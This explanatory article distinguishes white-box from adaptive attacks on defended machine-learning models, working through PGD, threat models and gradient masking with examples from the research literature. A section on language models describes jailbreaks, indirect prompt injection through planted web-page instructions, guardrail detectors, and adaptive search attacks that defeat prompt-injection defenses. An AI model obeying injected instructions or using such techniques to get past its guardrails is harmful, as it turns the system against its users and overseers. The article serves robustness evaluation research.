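# Adaptive attacks and white-box attacks on defended models: what separates them

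## What are a defended model and a white-box attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning systems fail when someone tries to make them fail. Researchers propose defenses, and then they, or often their colleagues, attack those defenses to find out whether they hold. People often confuse two terms for such attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the inside of the system, including the numerical weights that the network learned in training. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defense being attacked.

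Most of the working vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label.

### Adversarial examples

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. With images, the attacker usually starts from an ordinary picture that the classifier gets right and changes it very slightly. Write $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. A changed picture $x'$ is an adversarial example if

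$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

The first condition keeps the change small. A common measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, a typical limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031, and two pictures that close look the same to a person.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers tend to choose whichever version makes their result stronger. They use targeted attacks to evaluate a new attack, because success there implies success at the easier untargeted task, and untargeted attacks to evaluate a defense, because a model that withstands those also withstands targeted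 ones.

### The defended model

A defended model, or pipeline, is a model together with everything its builders add to protect it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write many defenses as $f(g(x))$, where $f$ is an ordinary trained classifier and $g$ is a preprocessor. For example, $g$ might be a denoising step meant to remove the attacker's changes while barely changing the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$.

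Some defenses need two more symbols. A detector $d(x)$ looks at the input and decides whether to let it through. Randomness $r$ enters when the defense makes a random choice each time it runs, such as how to shift or rescale the picture before classifying it. A pipeline with all of these parts looks like this:

$$F_r(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } d(x) = 1 \\ f(g_r(x)) & \text{if } d(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

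Few defenses use every part. In adversarial training, for example, developers train the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. This defense uses no preprocessor, detector or randomness, and is entirely in the weights of $f$.

The attacker must fool $F_r$, not just $f$. To do so, $x'$ has to stay within $\epsilon$, get past the detector, and still be misclassified after preprocessing, preferably for most values of $r$. An image that fools $f$ alone may meet none of these conditions. The added parts can also lower accuracy on clean inputs. A detector that rejects everything never lets a misclassification through, so Carlini and colleagues want the effect of refusals on clean accuracy to be reported for any defense that can refuse inputs.

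### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust can be checked only with a threat model, which specifies the attacker the model is supposed to withstand. Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker's goals and capabilities depend on the setting. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains little from making a harmless one look malicious. Attacks on images are usually restricted by the limit $\epsilon$, but a malware author can change any amount of the file as long as the program still does its damage.

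The threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking a defense. Suppose a defense's designers claim that it withstands changes of size up to 1.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures the overall size of a change. Someone who fools it with changes that are small in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest single entry, but exceed the $\ell_2$ limit has learned something useful about the system. They have not broken the defense, because the claim doesn't cover such changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-perturbation threat models are a poor match for real attackers. They defend using them on the grounds that the definition is precise and that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

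### Levels of access

Threat models usually describe what the attacker knows as a level of access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access from two kinds of black-box access, and other authors add a level between white-box and black-box.

| Access | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights and defense | Compute how any output changes with any input |
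| Grey-box | Something in between, such as the architecture without the weights | Build a similar model and practice on that |
| Black-box with scores | Can send inputs; gets back a score for each class or word | Compare scores to see which changes help |
| Black-box, outputs only | Can send inputs; gets back only the final label or text | See whether an attempt worked |

Papers define white-box attacks differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of the training data in white-box access, and classes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data as grey-box. Athalye and colleagues require only knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the defense, so they would call the same attacker white-box. NIST also says that its white-box definition includes adaptive attacks, which is one reason people treat the two terms as synonyms.

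White-box access normally covers the defense as well as the classifier. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. The usual exception is fresh randomness. Under the definition in Athalye and colleagues, the attacker knows the distribution from which the defense draws $r$, but not the draws it makes at test time. For example, if a defense shifts each picture by a random number of pixels between 0 and 10, the attacker knows the range of shifts and can run a private copy of the defense as often as they like. But they can't know which shift the defense will pick when their picture arrives.

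Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders could mount against a commercial service. Researchers still prefer white-box tests because a defense that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the converse does not hold.

### Logits, cross-entropy and PGD

An attacker uses the model's weights mostly to compute a gradient, the list of numbers that gives how fast some quantity rises or falls as each pixel changes. That quantity can't be the label itself, because nearly every tiny change to a picture leaves the label unchanged, which doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels.

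The scores behind the label are more useful. A classifier with $K$ classes computes a raw score for each one, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits, and the label is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in logits:

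$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 4, 2 and 1 to three classes, and the first class is correct. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.84, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.17. If an attacker nudges the picture until the logits are 2.5, 3 and 1, the correct class drops to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, and the label flips to the second class. The loss rises even before the label flips, so an attacker can follow it. Cross-entropy is the attack objective here, meaning the quantity used as a proxy for the model's failure. It is only a proxy because the attacker wants a wrong label, not a high loss for its own sake.

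The standard way to push the loss up is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test for image defenses. (It climbs when it attacks, despite the name.) In training, a developer computes how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. PGD runs the same kind of calculation on the pixels and adjusts them to bring the loss up:

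$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Reading from the inside out:

1. Run the current picture $x_t$ through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, so that each pixel has an instruction to go up or down (or, if the gradient is exactly zero, to stay put).
3. Move every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
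4. Project back onto $B$, the set of pictures within $\epsilon$ of the original. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm this just means clipping any pixel that has gone too far.

The attacker repeats this some number of times, often from a random starting point inside $B$.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500 and the attack can change it by at most 8/255, in steps of 2/255, so it must stay between 0.4686 and 0.5314. If the gradient is positive at every step, the first four steps take the pixel to 0.5078, 0.5157, 0.5235 and 0.5314, which is the upper limit. A fifth step would take it to 0.5392, so the projection returns it to 0.5314. If the gradient later turns negative, the pixel moves back down. A real attack updates all the pixels at once, and because they interact inside the network, the best direction for one can change as the others move.

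### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. There are really two quantities with that name. The true one, $R$, is the share of pictures for which no allowed change whatsoever produces a wrong label. The measured one, $R_A$, is the share for which a particular attack $A$ failed to find such a change. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, but it can't find one that doesn't, so

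$$R \le R_A \quad \text{for every attack } A.$$

Mądry and colleagues measured the size of the gap. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it with the same limit and step size as the worked pixel. The network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points, and even 45.8% is only an upper bound on its robustness.

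Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This was reasonable evidence that the bound was not very loose for the networks they studied, which were ordinary or adversarially trained classifiers with no preprocessor or detector.

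Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester counts a picture as broken when any of the attacks breaks it. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, one attack breaks numbers 1 to 40 and another breaks numbers 31 to 60. Measured separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 70%. Together they break 60 pictures, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

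Random testing can't replace attacks because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but typically only for a specific set of inputs, and often only for networks designed for such proofs. The evidence for most defenses is therefore a list of failed attacks, and its value depends on how good those attacks were.

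### The language-model counterparts

For language models, the attacks have different names. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get around a system's safeguards and obtain output it would normally refuse to give. Nasr and colleagues describe a jailbreaker as a user who defies the model's designer, and a prompt injector as a third party who tries to turn the system against its user. The injector might, for example, plant instructions in a web page that the model will read. NIST calls this third-party case "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for some attacks by users themselves. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

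The pipeline notation carries over fairly well. Safety training changes $f$. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text, acts as part of $g$. Random sampling of the model's next word supplies $r$. The detector $d$ becomes a guardrail model, a separate model that screens prompts or responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one that the company Sangfor put into production in March 2026. It uses a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records. Over the next three months, monitoring of live traffic found threats it had missed, some because the jailbreak technique was new and others because the training had not covered that kind of harmful content.

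Jailbreaks have no $\epsilon$, because the attacker can usually write anything. The capability part of the threat model instead covers which text the attacker controls (the whole prompt, or only a document that the model will read) and how many attempts they get. Access works as before, and it is a property of the threat model, not of the model being attacked. Anyone can download the weights of all eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, but the benchmark is a black-box test because its attacker may only submit a single prompt and read the reply.

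The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Here the measured rate is a lower bound, rather than an upper one, on what the best attacker could achieve. In the MLCommons results, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain harmful prompts to 18.65% on prompts rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. The 18.65% is an average over techniques, and an attacker who tried all eleven on each request and kept whichever worked would do at least as well. The bound is less reliable than it is for images, because checking whether a classifier gave the wrong label is trivial, while deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes judgment. Maple and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

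## What makes an attack adaptive, and how is that different from access?

Access describes what an attacker can see and do, while whether an attack is adaptive depends on how the attacker designed it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model.

An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defense, so it can stop being adaptive when the defense changes. If a developer tests a defense, finds a hole, patches it and reruns the old attack, the rerun is not an adaptive attack on the patched defense, because nobody designed it with the patch in mind. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data.

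Carlini and colleagues describe an adaptive adversary as one who adapts to the specific details of a defense and tries to invalidate its claims. They take the term from general computer security, where it means an adversary who responds to what the defender has done, citing Herley and van Oorschot (2017). They consider ready-made attacks a poor substitute because researchers tuned every existing attack, including its default settings, on the defenses that existed at the time, so it has a good chance of working badly on a new one.

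Tramèr and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one specifically designed to target a given defense. By their count, the share of new defenses tested against such an attack in their own papers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen defenses they selected, even though almost all had already been tested this way, which shows that an attack can be adaptive and still be bad.

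Nasr and colleagues add effort to the definition. Their adaptive attacker changes the attack strategy to counter the defense's design and also puts considerable resources into the attack. It seems better to treat tailoring and effort separately, since someone can tailor an attack carefully but run it for too few steps. That attack would be adaptive under the 2018 definition but inadequate under the 2025 one.

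All four definitions require the attacker to know how the finished defense works and to use that knowledge to design the attack. None of them mentions weights or gradients. Access still matters a little, because nobody can design an attack around a defense they know nothing about. But Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle even to black-box threat models, and Athalye and colleagues think any compelling threat model should give the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries. A defender who follows this advice can withhold the weights, but the attacker will still know enough to adapt.

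### The older vocabulary of knowledge

Earlier researchers classified attackers only by what the attackers knew. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked programs that sort PDF files into malicious and harmless by counting keywords. Both of their attackers knew the features and the type of classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker also had the trained model, while the limited-knowledge attacker had to collect other files and train a surrogate, a stand-in for the real classifier. These classifiers had no separate defense for an attacker to know about or miss.

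For the simplest classifiers, knowing the model is nearly enough to know how to attack it. A linear classifier multiplies each keyword count by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights keeps adding whichever keyword helps most until it reaches its cap, then moves on to the next. Biggio and colleagues got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier by adding 5 to 10 keywords. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, treats the perfect-knowledge attack as an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. That is reasonable for a linear classifier, because the best attack can be worked out from the weights.

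Perfect knowledge of a neural network doesn't guarantee a successful attack. When Biggio and colleagues ran gradient descent on a network's score with perfect knowledge, the attack stopped after a few steps for most malicious files, because the score was almost flat where they started. More of the attacks succeeded after they added a term to the objective that rewards resemblance to harmless files. Losing access to the trained model made much less difference. Before they added the new term, attacks built on surrogates trained with only 100 files did nearly as well as attacks built on the real classifiers.

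Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, applied this vocabulary to defenses that sit beside a classifier. They tested ten detectors, which try to flag adversarial images, against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker makes adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, unaware that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows about the detector and how its builders trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.
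- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

Carlini and Wagner credit these levels to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper has no zero-knowledge attacker. The name is also misleading, because the "zero" refers only to the detector. This attacker has access to the classifier's parameters, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Carlini and Wagner also use the word "oblivious", which is clearer. An oblivious attack is made as if the defense did not exist.

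Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse against the oblivious attack than their designers had believed. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner's heading for the tailored test was "adaptive, white-box attack", which combined adaptation and access in one label.

Some researchers later cited the 2017 paper as a reason to test against zero-knowledge attackers. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that there is no justification for studying that threat model, and that the 2017 paper had included it only to show that some defenses failed even against such attackers. They added that its authors regretted not saying so.

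### Access fixes the options and adaptation chooses among them

An attack involves four choices: an objective, a way to estimate which changes will improve it (for example, a gradient or a comparison of scores), a search procedure, and settings such as the number and size of the steps. The set $\mathcal{A}_K$ contains every combination of these choices open to an attacker with access $K$. Access determines which attacks are in the set, and an attacker adapts by choosing from it in light of the defense.

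More access gives a larger set, because someone who has the weights can always ignore them and just send queries:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{black-box}} \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{white-box}}$$

Let $F$ be the defended model, $R(F)$ its true robust accuracy, and $R_a(F)$ its measured accuracy under attack $a$. If the attacker has white-box access, PGD with its default settings is one member of the set, so

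$$R(F) \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{white-box}}} R_a(F) \;\le\; R_{\text{default PGD}}(F).$$

(A tester who runs several attacks and keeps the best result for each picture has, for this purpose, run one attack. If the defense makes random choices, each accuracy is an average over them.)

With unlimited computing power, the first two quantities would be equal, because the attacker could try every allowed picture. Nobody can do this in practice, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values and a limit of 8/255 allows each of them up to 17 settings, which makes about $10^{3780}$ pictures. Carlini and colleagues say that worst-case robustness can often be computed in theory but is usually intractable, so testers have to approximate it.

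Adaptation concerns the second inequality. Default PGD might be the best attack available or far from it, and the tester can't tell which from its result alone. The only way to show that a gap exists is to find a better attack. An adaptive attack is an attempt to find one, and it can fail. If its designer misjudges the defense, it may even do worse than default PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to check that their adaptive attacks beat every other attack on each image.

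A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one. But a particular white-box attack can still be weaker than a particular black-box attack. On one defense that Athalye and colleagues studied, adversarial images made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the defenders' own white-box attack left it at 80%.

Carlini and Wagner's attack on a detector by Gong and colleagues is a good example of what choosing an objective involves. The classifier sorts handwritten digits into $N$ classes and produces logits $Z_F(x)_1, \dots, Z_F(x)_N$. A separate network gives a detection score $Z_D(x)$, which is positive when it flags the picture as adversarial. An attacker has to get the wrong digit and keep the detection score negative at the same time. Carlini and Wagner folded both requirements into one function, $G$,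 with an extra class for adversarial pictures. For the $N$ ordinary classes, $G$ copies the classifier's logits. If $m(x)$ is the largest of those logits, the extra class gets the score

$$G_{N+1}(x) = m(x)\,\big(1 + Z_D(x)\big).$$

Suppose there are three ordinary classes with logits 4, 2 and 1. If the detection score is 0.5, the extra class gets $1.5 \times 4 = 6$, the highest value, so $G$ labels the picture adversarial. If the score is −0.5, the extra class gets $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, and the first class still has the highest value. An ordinary attack that pushes $G$ towards a wrong digit must therefore also evade the detector.

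Carlini and Wagner also built $G$ to be mostly linear, because their attack uses a single constant to balance the size of the change against the objective, and no constant works well if the objective varies by several orders of magnitude.

The detector had caught 98% of the images they made by attacking the undefended classifier. When they attacked $G$ instead, they succeeded every time. The average $\ell_2$ change to the image was 2.31, compared with 2.05 with no defense. They used the same search algorithm and had access to both networks in both tests.

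A related defense took less work to break. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, and it flagged 98.5% of those made on the original network. Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack only by running it on the retrained network. They kept the same objective and again succeeded every time.

### The two properties side by side

For language models, Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses against prompt injection that work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The attacks that come with AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, are static, meaning a tester sends the same inputs to every defense. Nasr and colleagues also ran a search that needs no gradients, in which a language model suggests changes to earlier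 attempts.

| | Oblivious or static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Carlini and Wagner attack the bare digit classifier using its weights. Gong's detector catches 98% of the images. | They attack the classifier and detector together through $G$ and succeed every time. |
| **Black-box** | Nasr and colleagues try AgentDojo's fixed injections on the two prompt defenses. Success rates are as low as 1%. | They run the search on the same defenses. It succeeds more than 95% of the time. |

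The rows record the access an attacker has, whether or not they use all of it. White-box access doesn't make an attack adaptive, because a tester who has every weight can still download an attack and run it on the bare classifier without considering what the defense does. Conversely, an attacker can adapt to a defense knowing only its design. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy of the defense on different data, attacked the copy with full gradients, and tried the resulting images on the original.

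Attacks are often both oblivious and static, but the two properties are different. A gradient attack run on an undefended classifier is oblivious but not static, since it produces new images for each classifier. An attack can also be neither oblivious nor static and still not be adaptive, such as default PGD run through the entire pipeline without considering the defense.

### How papers use the words

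Much of the confusion comes from papers that treat adaptation as the highest level of knowledge. Yu, Yu and Li (2019), in *AuxBlocks*, define attackers by which parameters they know. A black-box attacker knows neither the original model's parameters nor the defense's, a "static" attacker knows only the original model's, and an "adaptive" attacker knows both. Carlini and Wagner would call the static attacker oblivious, and "static" here does not refer to a fixed set of inputs.

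Under a definition like this, an attacker who has the parameters counts as adaptive, whether or not the attack suits the defense. AuxBlocks attaches small extra classifiers to a network and has all of them vote on the label. The adaptive attack on it tries to increase the sum of the voters' losses, but a high sum doesn't guarantee a wrong vote. Suppose there are three voters, and a loss of 2 is enough to flip any of them. Flipping all three this way gives a total of 6. Raising one voter's loss to 10 while leaving the others near zero gives a higher total, but the correct label still wins two to one. Yu and colleagues report that the defended model kept about 54.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full knowledge. An attack objective built around the vote might have reduced that accuracy further.

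In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) place adaptive attacks in the middle of three levels of attacker access. They studied defenses that compress and decompress a picture before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Their black-box attacker doesn't know about the compression but may use the classifier's gradients. They assign adaptive attacks to the grey-box level, where the attacker can run the compression but can't compute gradients through it. Their white-box attacker has full access.

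The practical reason for this is that a grey-box attacker could carry out two of Räber and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which run the real compression forwards and replace it with something simpler when computing gradients. Another of their adaptive attacks needs white-box access. Some of the compression models have a setting that controls how realistic the output looks, and this attack computes gradients through the same model at a different setting. Räber and colleagues also describe adaptation as studying the defense and looking for ways to defeat it, which is close to the usual definition and fits any level of access that reveals the design.

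It also helps to separate the effort behind the paper's attacks from their design. Räber and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps unless they stated otherwise. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the attack took to converge.

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) takes over Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers and renames them black-box and white-box. As a result, the same two attackers have gone by quite different names:

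| Work | Attacks the undefended model, unaware of the defense | Knows the defense and its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Zero-knowledge | Perfect-knowledge; "adaptive, white-box" |
| Yu and colleagues | Static | Adaptive |
| *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* | Black-box | White-box |
| Räber and colleagues | Black-box | White-box, with "adaptive" one level below |

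So a claim that a defense withstands black-box attacks may mean that it withstood an attacker who had all the classifier's weights but did not know about the defense. Readers would ordinarily take "black-box" to mean that the attacker had none of the weights.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, does better by using separate scales for the attacker's knowledge of the classifier (black-box to white-box) and of the detector (zero to perfect). This makes clear how much the attacker knows about each. It doesn't cover how the attacker used that knowledge, and someone with perfect knowledge of a detector can still run an off-the-shelf attack on it.

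Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that authors used terms like "white-box" and "black-box" to mean different things. Rather than redefine the terms, they suggested listing what the attacker gets: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the random draws or only their distribution, and whether the attacker can send queries and what the model returns. This list describes the attacker's access, but to show that an attack was adaptive, an author also has to say what they changed in it because of the defense.

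### Other meanings of "adaptive"

In cryptography, an attack is called adaptive if the attacker can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the queries are encrypted messages submitted for decryption. Cryptographers assume that every attacker knows the algorithm, so they don't need a special word for attackers who do.

The theory of online algorithms, which must act on each request before the next one arrives, distinguishes "adaptive" from "oblivious" adversaries. An adaptive adversary picks each request after seeing what the algorithm did with earlier ones, while an oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. Even the oblivious adversary knows the algorithm and lacks only its random draws, which is very close to white-box access as Athalye and colleagues define it. Someone who studies a randomized image defense, designs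 a picture to beat it on average and submits that picture once has made an adaptive attack in the sense used for defended models, but is an oblivious adversary in the sense used for online algorithms.

Some attack software adapts in a narrower way. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, cuts its step size when the loss stops improving fast enough. It follows the same rule on every model, and the person running it doesn't need to know what the defense is.

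People also call an attack adaptive when it reacts to the target's earlier answers. Almost every iterative attack does this, including default PGD. Nasr and colleagues describe this feedback loop as the common structure behind most adaptive attacks on language models, but they don't treat it as sufficient. For example, GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack that searches for a short string to add to a prompt, reacts to about 256,000 answers in a single run (500 steps with 512 queries each). Nasr and colleagues still don't count it as adaptive when researchers apply it unchanged to a new defense.

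## How can PGD with full access to the whole pipeline still miss?

White-box access lets an attacker read the defense's code, inspect its logits, plot its loss or rebuild any part of it, but at each step default PGD uses only the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image. If that gradient is zero, accurate only over a tiny distance, or computed for the wrong quantity, the attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist within the allowed perturbation.

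Researchers call the most common form of this problem gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues use the term for defenses that lack useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. When a defense's design makes masking unavoidable, Athalye and colleagues call it obfuscated gradients. Carlini and colleagues point out that masking can make an attack fail without removing any adversarial examples. When this happens, measured robust accuracy rises although true robust accuracy has not changed.

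### A gradient of exactly zero

A constructed example shows how completely PGD can fail. Take a linear classifier with two classes. Its logit gap, the correct class's logit minus the other one's, is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$\Delta(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i$$

The 3,072 inputs match a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is either 2.28 or −2.28. Suppose that the gap for some picture is 200, the limit is 8/255, and no pixel is too close to black or white to move the full distance. If the attacker moves every pixel by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the gap, the total change is

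$$3072 \times 2.28 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 219.7.$$

The gap falls from 200 to about −20, and the label flips. So an adversarial example exists.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, and its gradient with respect to pixel $i$ is

$$-\,p_{\text{wrong}}\, w_i, \quad \text{where } p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}.$$

At a gap of 200, the probability of the wrong class is about $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, as is its sign, so PGD never moves, however many steps it runs. Random starting points don't help either, because they typically shift the gap by only two or three, and the gradient stays at zero until the gap drops to about 104.

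An attacker who looks only at PGD's output sees a loss of zero and an unchanged image, which a very robust model would also produce. An attacker who also looks at the logits sees that they are 200 apart and can guess that softmax is the cause. The adaptive attack uses the same weights and search procedure but maximizes $-\Delta$ instead of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of $-\Delta$ is $-w_i$, which doesn't shrink as the gap grows. A single step of 8/255 then succeeds, and four steps of 2/255 take the gap to 145, 90, 35 and −20.

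Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy would also work here. The gap becomes 20, and the wrong class gets a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The computer can still store a number that small, and PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Croce and Hein describe the same problem in real networks, where multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves every predicted label unchanged but can make the sign of the cross-entropy gradient zero.

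Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the choice of loss matters by running 100 steps of PGD with several losses against published defenses. For most of the CIFAR-10 defenses, switching from cross-entropy to a loss on the logit gap lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points. The exception was neural level sets. Cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.12%, barely below the 81.30% on clean images, while the logit-gap loss cut it to 40.07%. The logit-gap loss is not always the better choice, though. Against MMA training, it left accuracy at 48.66%, compared with 47.69% for cross-entropy.

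Underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero, is often only part of the reason PGD fails. Pang and colleagues proposed a defense that trains a network to place each picture's internal features near a fixed center for its class. They took the centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ from what they call the Max-Mahalanobis distribution. The network assigns a picture $x$ to the class whose center is nearest to its feature vector $h(x)$. To run standard attacks, they used the negative distance to each center as the logit for that class.

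Tramèr and colleagues looked at these logits and found the largest near 0 and the rest near −200. That reminded them of defensive distillation, an earlier defense that attackers had broken by dividing the logits by a large constant. Doing the same here lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. If underflow had been the whole problem, rescaling should have done far more. They then dropped the softmax and the cross-entropy altogether and, for each wrong class $t$ in turn, minimized

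$$\|h(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2.$$

This pulls the features straight towards the center of a wrong class, and closeness to a center decides the label. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

Verma and Swami's defense, based on error-correcting codes, had a flaw that was easier to find in the source code than in the paper. The defense trains several networks, each to answer a different yes-or-no question about the picture. Every class has a codeword, which is the list of answers it should produce, and the defense picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' answers. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5.

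The second number can't be an accurate measure of robustness. A limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker turn every picture the same uniform gray, and with ten equally common classes, no classifier can get more than 10% of identical pictures right. The designers had cited the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues saw evidence for it because the accuracy did not fall to zero.

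To compute the loss, the code applied a sigmoid to each network's output, then a logarithm, a softmax, and another logarithm. Such chains of exponentials and logarithms can cancel out algebraically but lose information in finite precision. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used the logit gap as the attack objective, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then reduced it to below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong labels separately, with five starts per label, and keeping any success along the way. These extra attempts would probably have achieved little while the gradients were broken.

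### A gradient that holds only nearby

Gradients can also be nonzero and correctly computed but useless a short distance away. Xiao and colleagues designed the k-Winners-Take-All defense to produce such gradients. At each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. If a layer holds the values 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00, and $k$ is 1, the output is 3.00, 0, 0. If a minute change to the picture raises the second value to 3.01, the output becomes 0, 3.01, 0, which changes the input to every later layer. The gradient at the original picture describes only what happens while the first value stays the largest, so it can't be used to predict the switch.

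Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted how the logits changed along a random direction from a clean image. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the logits stayed roughly flat, jumped, and flattened again. A normal PGD step of 2/255 is about 0.8% of the brightness scale, so it lands many jumps away from where the attacker computed the gradient.

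Their adaptive attack averages the gradient over a cloud of nearby points:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_x L(x + \delta_j, y)$$

Here $M$ is 20,000 and each $\delta_j$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Averaging tends to cancel the effects peculiar to individual plateaus, which leaves the direction that many of them share. An attack of 100 steps takes about two million gradient computations per picture. The attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and an adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%.

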